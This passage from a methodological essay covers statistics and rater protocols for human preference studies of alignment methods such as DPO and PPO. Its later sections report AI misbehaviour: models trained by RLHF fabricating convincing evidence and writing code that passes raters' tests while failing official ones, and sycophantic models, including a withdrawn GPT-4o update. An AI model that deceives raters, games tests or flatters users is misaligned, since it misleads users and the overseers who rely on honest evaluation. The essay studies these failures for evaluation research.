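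Raters are a second source of repetition, because each volunteer judged about 25 pairs and some may like DPO's style more than others do. The same formula applies, with m = 25 and ρ as the correlation between two judgments by the same person. Because m is so much larger, a correlation of only 0.03 would widen the interval enough to include 50%. That correlation would arise if volunteers' rates of choosing DPO typically differed from the average by about 9 percentage points, which is quite plausible. Calculating the actual correlation requires the individual judgments, which the paper's summary table doesn't provide.

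Tests with answer keys have the same problem when several questions are about the same text. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for these clusters, and shows that on popular tests they can be more than three times as large as those that treat each question as independent.

### Why more ratings can't replace more prompts or more training runs

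A study can grow in three ways: more ratings of each pair of answers, more prompts, or more training runs of each method. These reduce different parts of the uncertainty. Suppose researchers train R models with each method, match them up in R pairs, and spread n prompts evenly over the pairs, with m ratings per prompt. Leaving aside differences between raters, the variance of the win rate is approximately

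$$\text{Var}(\hat W) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rating}}}{nm}$$

The three terms come from chance differences between training runs, the chance selection of prompts, and disagreement between raters. Collecting more ratings per prompt reduces only the rater term, while using more prompts reduces both the prompt and rater terms. Only more training runs reduce the training term.

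The table below shows what this means for a win rate near 50%. It uses the correlation of 0.28 from the DPO study and, for illustration, an assumed standard deviation of 3 percentage points in the true win rate across pairs of training runs.

| Runs per method | Prompts | Ratings per prompt | Total judgments | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1 | 150 | ±9.9 points |
| 1 | 150 | 4 | 600 | ±8.0 points |
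| 1 | 600 | 1 | 600 | ±7.1 points |
| 1 | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | ±6.0 points |
| 5 | 600 | 1 | 600 | ±4.8 points |

Five runs with 600 judgments compare the methods more precisely than one run with 6,000. They need more training but no extra ratings. A paper with a single run cannot measure the first term, so it would leave that term out and report a margin of ±1.3 points for the 6,000 judgments. That margin would be correct for comparing the two finished models but far too small for comparing the two methods.

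Scores vary between training runs of the same method. Li retrained five methods three times each at 1.5 billion parameters, and the standard deviation of their scores on the mathematics problems ranged from 0.2 points for one variant of DPO to 1.8 for SimPO. At 3 billion parameters, two runs of DPO scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Win rates may vary more or less than these scores, and few papers that report win rates repeat the training, so the 3 points in the table are only a reasonable guess.

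Repeated runs also need checking, because identical results may mean that the runs were not independent. Li's first three runs of DPO all scored exactly 51.18%. The software that shuffled the training data did not use the random number meant to make the runs differ, so Li had in effect trained the same model three times. In the study of 20 methods, 12 methods each ended all five runs with exactly the same loss, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the study's significance tests.

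### Ties

Researchers can force raters to choose, or allow ties and decide how to count them. This decision barely mattered in the DPO study, which had very few ties. It matters more in the comparison where GPT-4 preferred PPO 42% of the time and DPO 30%. PPO's win rate is 58% if ties are excluded and 56% if each tie counts as half a win. A paper should report wins, losses and ties separately, because readers can't tell from either win rate that GPT-4 had no preference in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

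Ties also reduce power, because a test of which model is better depends on the comparisons with a winner. In a study of 100 comparisons, a result of 42 wins, 30 losses and 28 ties could easily be chance, but the same percentages would be significant in a study of 300.

### Testing many things and reporting the best

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test. If none of Li's 19 variants had really differed from DPO, and the tests had been independent, the chance of at least one significant result would have been 62%. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each variant needed a p-value below 0.26%. ORPO's lead, with a p-value of 1.3%, missed that threshold but would have counted as significant in a study of ORPO alone.

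With the correction for 19 tests, detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 367 comparisons per test instead of 194. The number of tests also grows quickly when a study scores several qualities. Janiak and colleagues compared four methods on five qualities, and testing every pair of methods on every quality would take 30 tests. It is usually better to name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

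Choosing the best version of a model on the test prompts also inflates its win rate, though less visibly. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training, and often report the best one. Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each is compared with it on 200 prompts. If their errors are independent, the best will win about 55% of its comparisons on average. Errors on shared prompts are usually correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring its win rate on another avoids the problem.

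Rafailov and colleagues measured win rates at several temperatures on the test posts and reported the best for each method, which probably inflated both methods' figures a little. They did not use the human ratings to choose the temperatures, so the 58% is much less affected.

Stopping a study as soon as the result is significant also makes a false positive more likely. If researchers check for significance after each of five equal batches of ratings, the risk rises from 5% to about 14%. With ten batches, it is about 19%. Statistical methods for planned interim checks keep the risk at 5%, but researchers must choose one before they start.

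### What to fix before the first rating

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a comparison of alignment methods, the plan should name the models or training runs, the source of the prompts, the sampling temperatures and the exact question raters will answer. It should also specify the number of prompts and ratings, how to handle ties, the reasons for excluding a rater, and the one comparison that will decide the claim.

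A plan published before a study begins lets readers tell which decisions came before the results. In the DPO study, a plan could have set out how to choose between the two GPT-4 prompts and how to handle late volunteers. Nothing suggests that Rafailov and colleagues made these decisions to favour DPO, but readers of most papers see only the analysis that the researchers chose to publish.

A preregistered comparison can still be unfair, for example if the plan specifies a badly tuned baseline. Preregistration also allows unplanned analyses, which often produce the most interesting results, as long as researchers label them as unplanned.

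### How to show that two methods are equally good

Sometimes a paper needs to show that a new method is about as good as an old one, for instance when the new one is simpler or takes less compute. This was part of the case for DPO. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small study will find no significant difference between almost any two methods. When the Stanford volunteers compared SFT with PPO, for example, the interval for SFT's win rate was 34% to 52%, which is compatible with either two equally good models or a large lead for PPO.

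An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the methods differ by a meaningful amount. The researchers first choose the largest departure from a 50% win rate that they would consider unimportant, say 5 points. They then have to show that the true win rate lies between 45% and 55%. They usually do this with two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit, and the methods count as equivalent if the win rate passes both. This means the whole 90% confidence interval must fall between the limits.

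Showing that two methods are equally good takes more data than many people expect. If they are exactly equal, researchers need about 860 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of showing that they are equal to within 5 points. They need about 2,400 for a margin of 3 points and about 5,400 for 2 points. Showing only that a new method is no worse than the old one takes fewer comparisons, because researchers need to test only the lower limit.

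A study should also compare the methods directly with each other. When Gorbatovski and colleagues compared summaries with reference texts, APO Zero won 92.6% of the time and ORPO won 90.2%. Nearly every method beat these references, which squeezes real differences between methods into a narrow range at the top of the scale. If we leave out ties and assume that each method has a single fixed strength, the two scores imply that APO Zero would beat ORPO about 58% of the time, a lead as large as DPO's over PPO among the Stanford volunteers.

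## How are protocols for human raters designed?

A rater protocol sets who compares the outputs, what question they answer and which of their answers the researchers keep. A win rate of 58% means little unless we know these rules. Four studies from large laboratories used quite different protocols: OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and its later InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), which compared Meta's chat models with rivals such as ChatGPT.

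| | Raters | How they answered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | Trained contractors, usually one per comparison | Nine-point scale from one summary to the other | 73% with each other |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | About 40 trained contractors | Ranking with ties, a score from 1 to 7, yes/no questions | 73% with each other |
| Anthropic | Crowd workers and freelancers | Choice between two replies, with strength of preference | 63% with researchers |
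| Meta, Llama 2 | Three per prompt, about 4,000 prompts | Seven-point scale | Gwet's AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 |

Gwet's AC2 corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and gives partial credit when raters choose nearby points on a scale. The last column can't be used to rank the protocols, because the pairs differed in difficulty.

### Who rates

Crowd workers take short paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. They are numerous and work quickly, but researchers know little about them. MTurk workers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data, and did so much faster than the freelancers it hired on Upwork. Even in a large crowd, a few people can produce most of the data. When Anthropic reviewed its MTurk workers, it found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

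Contractors stay with a project longer and can ask questions. OpenAI's summarisation team ran a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. This contact probably makes ratings more consistent, but it also teaches raters what the researchers like.

Experts are necessary when an ordinary rater can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech had ten current or former staff of a university probability course compare model-written feedback on students' work. Few crowd workers could have judged whether a comment on the Central Limit Theorem was useful.

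Raters who did not write a prompt have to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the prompts and could misread the writer's intent. Anthropic's workers avoided this problem by writing their own messages and choosing between two replies. However, people paid to chat may not ask what people with a real task would ask.

### What screening does to the data

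OpenAI's summarisation team paid candidate raters to train on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, the candidates immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest raters.

To screen candidate raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI had them flag sensitive text, rank model answers, write replies to sensitive prompts, and say for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The question about topics and groups was included because OpenAI wanted raters who understood many groups, but OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

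Anthropic screened raters by spot-checking how well they wrote, guessing that good writers would also be good judges of answers. It did not screen for agreement, and a later check found that raters agreed with its researchers 63% of the time.

Screening raters for agreement with the researchers makes ratings more reliable because it removes people who misunderstand the task or click at random, but it also removes people who understand the task and prefer different answers. Suppose the researchers like short answers, and the new method writes them. Among the candidate raters, 40% share this taste and choose the new method's answer 80% of the time. The other 60% like detail and choose it 30% of the time. Together, the candidates choose it 50% of the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5), but if screening kept only those who like short answers, the rate would be 80%.

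The researchers also choose the new method 80% of the time. If people's choices vary independently, candidates who like short answers agree with a researcher on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, while candidates who like detail agree on only 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%. A long enough test with a cutoff of 55% agreement keeps nearly all of the first group and rejects nearly all of the second. This screening raises agreement among raters from 50% to 68%, which makes the study look more reliable, but it also raises the new method's win rate from 50% to 80% even though the public is evenly divided.

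*Learning to summarize from human feedback* openly defines a good summary as one that its researchers would judge good, and they hired raters because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. Testing raters by their agreement with the researchers suits that purpose, but it is the wrong test for a claim about what people in general prefer.

The benefits of screening raters are also uncertain. The second group of InstructGPT raters, who took no screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The two groups may have judged comparisons of different difficulty, so this doesn't show that screening failed. But OpenAI's summarisation team also found that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not improve its reward model.

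A safer screen tests raters' understanding with pairs that have a right answer, such as a pair in which one summary contradicts the post. When a screen is as strict as AlpacaFarm's, which kept 16 of 34 raters, readers need to know what the rejected raters preferred.

### Written instructions

Vague instructions can add noise to ratings, but *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF, warns that they can also bias ratings in a consistent direction and pass that bias on to the model. A mismatch between raters and researchers can also shape a model. In a 2019 OpenAI project, raters preferred summaries that copied sentences from the article, and the model learned to copy, producing results that the raters thought were good but the researchers did not.

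OpenAI's next team therefore wrote detailed guidance that listed six qualities of a summary, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Raters also saw a worked example and learned through practice and feedback how to weigh one quality against another. For news articles, the team asked raters to put less emphasis on fluent sentences, because the reference summaries had originally been bullet points.

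InstructGPT's raters needed instructions for cases where helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted. In the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first, but raters could prefer an answer that was much more helpful if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and didn't concern a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. Raters had put helpfulness first when producing the training data, so the model was trained and evaluated under different priorities.

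Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a variety of views would make up for less checking. It told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Open-ended instructions capture people's own preferences more closely, but they also let raters reward answers that only look good.

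Raters' standards can shift even under fixed instructions. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 finding by Shankar and colleagues that people refine their criteria as they grade, and that some criteria depend on the answers they see. A team should therefore try out its instructions on a few people, revise the text, and then make no further changes to it and discard the trial ratings.

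### What the rater sees

OpenAI's summarisation raters read each summary before the post it summarised and wrote down what they took the summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. The step takes time, but it matches how people use summaries.

Meta's raters judged only the final reply in a conversation. This keeps the comparison controlled but can miss a model that goes wrong over several turns. Anthropic's workers chose a reply at each turn and continued from the one they preferred. This is closer to real use, but each model then has to continue a conversation that the other model partly wrote.

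If the study will also test an automated judge, raters must not see the judge's verdict first. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment before giving their own mostly followed it, even when it was wrong. Ratings collected this way would exaggerate how well the judge agrees with people.

### The response format

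In a forced choice, the rater must pick one of two answers. This is simple, but raters who see no difference have to guess. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people on Prolific to choose between arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged 10 pairs from a pool of 50. Two raters who judged the same pair agreed only 56% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.118. Forced choice makes it impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from different views about what is persuasive and how much came from guessing.

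Allowing ties lets raters report that they have no clear preference, but how often they use the option varies widely. In the DPO study, Stanford volunteers said they couldn't tell which output was better in about 1% of comparisons. When Meta compared its largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT, 31.5% of comparisons were ties, with 36% wins and 32.5% losses for Llama 2. The tasks differed, but the wording of the options and the rating scale probably matter too.

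A tie can also mean that both answers are bad. Woodrow and colleagues let raters say that neither piece of feedback was fit for students, which they did in 3% of comparisons. In a study of weaker models, this option could show that the winner is still not good enough to use.

Graded scales record how strongly a rater prefers an answer. OpenAI's summarisation team used a nine-point scale and worked out how confident each rater had to be before the team could expect to agree with them 80% of the time. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which workers expressed only the weakest preference, and treated the rest as equal. Dropping weak preferences is reasonable for training data but can inflate a win rate. Suppose raters have strong preferences on 60 of 100 pairs and choose the new method in 40 of those, while their weak preferences on the other 40 pairs split evenly. The new method's win rate is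 60% across all the pairs and 67% without the weak ones.

Rating each quality on a separate scale shows why raters preferred an answer. OpenAI's raters scored summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Each scale had written anchors. For example, a summary with any claim that wasn't in the post could score at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy. PPO improved all four scores, with the largest gain in coverage. In Woodrow and colleagues' study, the DPO model's feedback scored higher than GPT-4o's for insight (3.13 against 2.79 out of 5), but no differently for sounding natural.

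Scales for harm are harder to write. Ouyang and colleagues first asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped this question because raters had to speculate about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower yes/no questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Anthropic had workers try to provoke harmful replies and then choose the *more* harmful one, so "preferred" marked the worse reply in that part of its data.

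### Blinding and random order

Raters who know which model wrote an answer may favour the model they expect to be better or the one their colleagues built. Woodrow and colleagues hid the models' names and the number of models from raters, and randomised the presentation. Raters preferred the DPO model's feedback in 56.8% of comparisons and GPT-4o's in 40.2%.

The same course used both models during marking, where teaching assistants could pick either model's feedback or write their own. When they picked a model's feedback, they chose the DPO model's 58%, 52% and 67% of the time on three assignments. Only one assistant marked each problem, and the problems changed every time, so the variation could come from the assistant, the problem or the model. The blind study avoids this ambiguity by giving several raters the same material.

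The 56.8% result is limited evidence for DPO because GPT-4o had no training on the course, while the DPO model had learned from the course staff's preferences. Raters compared the DPO and SFT models with GPT-4o but not with each other, so we can't tell from this result how much DPO added to ordinary fine-tuning.

Showing the two responses in random order matters because raters who can't decide may lean toward one side of the screen. Suppose a new method and the baseline are equally good, and raters can't tell their responses apart on 30% of pairs and always pick the left one when unsure. If the new method is always on the left, it wins 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 65% of comparisons, instead of the 50% it would win with random order.

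Protocols should also hide the evaluation prompts from a model's developers, who could otherwise tune the model to them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept its human evaluation prompts from the teams building the models for this reason.

### How many raters per pair, and what to do when they disagree

Adding prompts usually improves the precision of a win rate more than adding ratings of the same prompts, but a study with one rating per pair can't measure disagreement between raters. OpenAI's summarisation team compromised by sending most comparisons to one rater and drawing 10% to 20% of each rater's work from a shared pool.

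Majority votes give cleaner labels. Where the team had enough shared comparisons, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three raters 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right and raters made independent mistakes, the majority should have reached 3 × 0.72² − 2 × 0.72³ ≈ 81%. The smaller gain would be expected if raters tend to make mistakes on the same hard pairs and the researchers are sometimes wrong themselves.

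Voting also discards the margin, since a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote both become one win. A method that slightly more people prefer on every prompt could therefore appear to win every time. To estimate the share of people who prefer a method, researchers should count each rating separately.

Raters agree most after discussing the comparisons. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can correct misreadings, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague. After discussion, the ratings are no longer independent, so a study should record everyone's first answer beforehand.

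Agreement can be low even when raters are careful. In *Llama 2*, agreement was lower when two models had similar win rates and higher when one was clearly better. Disagreement will usually be highest when comparing two good methods, which is the main comparison in most papers.

### Attention checks, exclusions and pay

An attention check is an item with an obvious answer, such as a pair in which one summary belongs to a different post, used to catch raters who click at random. The number of checks matters because a random clicker passes a single check half the time. Using four checks and excluding anyone who fails at least two removes 69% of random clickers. It also removes only about 1% of careful raters, assuming they fail one check in twenty on average.

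Researchers should set the rules for excluding raters before they see any win rates, because excluding raters afterwards lets them choose the result. Disagreement with other raters is a poor reason to exclude someone, because doing so punishes unusual tastes.

Raters' standards can also change during a long project. To detect this, OpenAI's summarisation team included comparisons between SFT summaries and human-written ones in most batches. A shift in raters' preference between the two would have shown that their standards had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant.

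Paying raters per task encourages speed, while hourly pay encourages care but is harder to arrange on crowd platforms. OpenAI paid its summarisation raters by the hour. Anthropic raised its pay when workers pointed out that some of its models took longer to respond. A time limit should be based on a trial run, because a tight one makes raters skim, which most affects their judgments of long answers.

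### Raters who use language models to do the work

A rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot and reports its choice is submitting an automated judgment as a human one. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions they made to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had answered or materially helped with 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise over time. But 68% of the workers had used it at least once, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

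About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, so preference studies can be affected too. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 from studies whose instructions visibly banned AI. The 1% figure could be too low, since most of these workers also used other chatbots, or too high, since all of them used ChatGPT every week.

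Suspected use of language models by participants varies widely between recruitment platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a survey on privacy and drones, run in summer 2025 with about 50 people in each of five groups. Xu and Malkin suspected fewer than 10% of Prolific participants of using a language model for at least one written answer, but more than 80% on MTurk. All participants had approval rates above 98%, so a high approval rate offered little protection against suspected use. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a language model, but detection errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

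Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen signs that workers had used language models, most often a suspicious style or very fast completion. When they found such use, 57% excluded the answers and 14% kept them without special treatment.

AI-assisted responses are easiest to detect from respondents' behaviour. Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign. Text detectors work well against simple uses of AI, but Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that their accuracy fell toward chance when agents imitated a whole respondent. Combining behavioural traces worked better than the best existing detector. Ordinary attention checks are becoming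 less useful because language models can pass them, a problem that *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) also raises.

A pairwise comparison records only a click, so there is no text to inspect for signs that a rater used AI. Researchers can log whether a rater copies the answers from the page or switches tabs, and can ask for a typed reason on a few pairs. Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected use but also lowered the quality of the answers. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin suspected no AI use in the group they had asked to avoid it, but use was already so low there that this could be chance.

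If 1% of ratings come from a chatbot, the win rate can change by at most 1 percentage point. Small studies are more vulnerable, since a single rater using a chatbot among the 11 who judged the DPO pairs would have supplied about 9% of the judgments. The risk is greater still when researchers use the ratings to validate an automated judge. If people agree with the judge 65% of the time, and 10% of the ratings secretly come from that judge, measured agreement rises to about 68.5%.

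### Can other researchers repeat a human evaluation?

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) searched published work on language technology for human evaluations that a group of laboratories could repeat. Only 13% of the papers were practical to repeat and had enough information available, even after the team asked the original authors for help. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made a repeat hard to justify. The group decided to standardise the experiments before running each of them twice.

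This means that nobody can check most of the original conclusions, though they may be correct, and that researchers have rarely tested a published win rate with a second group of raters. The problem also occurs in privacy research. Xu and Malkin first hoped to repeat an existing privacy survey but struggled to find a suitable one, partly because some papers did not include the full questionnaire.

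### A worked protocol

Suppose a team wants to know whether people prefer DPO's or PPO's summaries of Reddit posts. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Models and posts.** Train each method five times from the same SFT model, with equal tuning, and match the runs in five pairs. Draw 600 posts that no model has seen, 120 for each pair of runs.
2. **Raters.** Recruit 72 English-speaking adults on Prolific with no connection to the team. Ask two questions to check that they understood the instructions, but don't screen for taste.
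3. **Instructions.** Write one page with two examples that come from neither method. Try it on ten other people, revise it, then fix the text and publish the plan.
4. **Display.** Show the post and both summaries without model names. Randomise the sides so that each method appears on the left half the time for every rater.
5. **Question.** Ask which summary would be more useful to someone who hasn't read the post. Offer four answers: left, right, equally good, and neither usable. Then ask whether each summary says anything that the post doesn't support.
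6. **Workload.** Give each rater ten pairs, two from each pair of runs. This yields 720 judgments, with one rating for 480 posts and two for the other 120. Under the previous section's assumptions about raters and training runs, this would detect a true win rate of about 57% four times in five.
7. **Checks.** Add four pairs in which one summary belongs to another post. Replace anyone who gets two or more wrong, before anyone looks at the win rates.
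8. **Language models.** Ask raters not to use them. Log copying, tab switching and time, and request a typed reason for two pairs. Write down in advance which patterns count as suspicious.
9. **Pay.** Set a fixed fee from the trial run's typical time, with no bonus for speed or for agreeing with others.
10. **Analysis.** Report DPO's win rate as the one main result, counting "equally good" and "neither usable" as half a win. Keep both ratings when two raters disagree, and calculate an interval that allows for repeated posts, raters and training runs. Repeat the analysis without the suspicious raters.

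The paper should then report:

- how many people rated, where the team found them, their basic demographics, their pay and any connection to the authors
- how many people failed the screening, how many the team excluded later, and why
- the full instructions, the examples and a picture of the screen
- how the team chose the prompts, and the sampling settings for each model
- whether raters knew which model wrote what, and how the team set the order
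- the number of times raters chose each option, including ties
- ratings per pair and per rater, with agreement both as a percentage and corrected for chance
- the rule on language models, how many raters looked suspicious, and the result without them
- every change to the plan after rating began
- each individual judgment, with anonymous codes for the rater, the prompt and the training run

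## Do raters' preferences measure alignment?

A protocol like the one above can show whether people prefer DPO's summaries to PPO's, but not which model is better aligned, because people may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy, honesty or safety.

### Why preferences are a reasonable measure

Developers build assistants for people to use, so people's opinions of the answers are an obvious way to test them. A single preference also covers relevance, clarity, tone and tact. Every other measure also depends on someone's preference about what counts as good, usually that of a few researchers. Nobody has a better general criterion for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence or planning a holiday.

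Preferences also track many real faults. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of Prolific workers to mark ten types of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and a different group to rate each text's overall quality. Six types of error lowered the ratings, and the other four were too rare to reveal much about their effect. But refusals to answer lowered ratings the most, and by much more than factual errors or statements that misrepresented the prompt.

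### Errors that raters miss

Raters may give accuracy little weight because they don't care about it, or because they don't notice errors. A second experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests they often don't notice. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers with each error, excluding refusals.

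| Style of answer | Factual error, crowd workers | Factual error, researchers | Misrepresents prompt, crowd workers | Misrepresents prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowd workers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in those answers as in the cautious ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the differences they found between styles could be chance, but the gap between the workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is too large to be chance. The gap appeared even though the workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Complex language did little to hide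 factual errors from the workers, but it did hide repetition, which they saw in 3.2% of complex answers and the researchers saw in 15.2%.

The last two columns matter most for studies of summaries, because raters could have caught those errors by rereading the prompt. More assertive answers also got higher quality ratings (correlation 0.68), so a method that only made a model sound more confident could raise its win rate.

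Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can exploit such weaknesses. They used PPO to train two models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the question task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming model was rewarded when its programs passed two simple tests. Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

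| After RLHF | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. On the question task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but only the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote.

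*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later check by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems with the training. The code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) to 482, which, by GPT-4o's estimate, made more than 85% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. Chandna and colleagues restored the passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

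This undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but not the finding that raters approved more wrong answers. The original study is still good evidence that approval can rise by 6 to 14 points without a matching gain in correctness, but weak evidence about how often that happens. Chandna and colleagues checked only the question task with the general reward, and they did not repeat the human study.

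### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views, a result that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also takes as its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns this taste into more sycophancy. The ideal result of RLHF is

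$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)}$$

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and k is how strongly training favors high rewards. Sycophancy increases on a prompt exactly when the average of e^{kr} is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, training has few agreeing answers to amplify, so the increase is close to zero.

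Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and raters prefer the endorsement to the correction in 60% of comparisons. If the answers differ in no other way, DPO training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 0.2, endorsements rise from 30% to about 76%. The new model would also beat the old one in about 55% of comparisons, so a paper would report the change as an improvement.

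*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) measured both how people rated a model's answers and how the answers affected them. In one experiment, 804 people read advice about an invented conflict, and in another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. In both, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. But they were more convinced that they (or the person in the story) were in the right, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% lower in the first experiment and 10% lower in the second. These were stated intentions, and some people in the second experiment may have been in the right. Still, a study that measured only preferences would have favoured the sycophantic model, even though most people would probably not want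 their friends to get its advice.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

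Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations showed no cause for alarm, and the small share of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the model.

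The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

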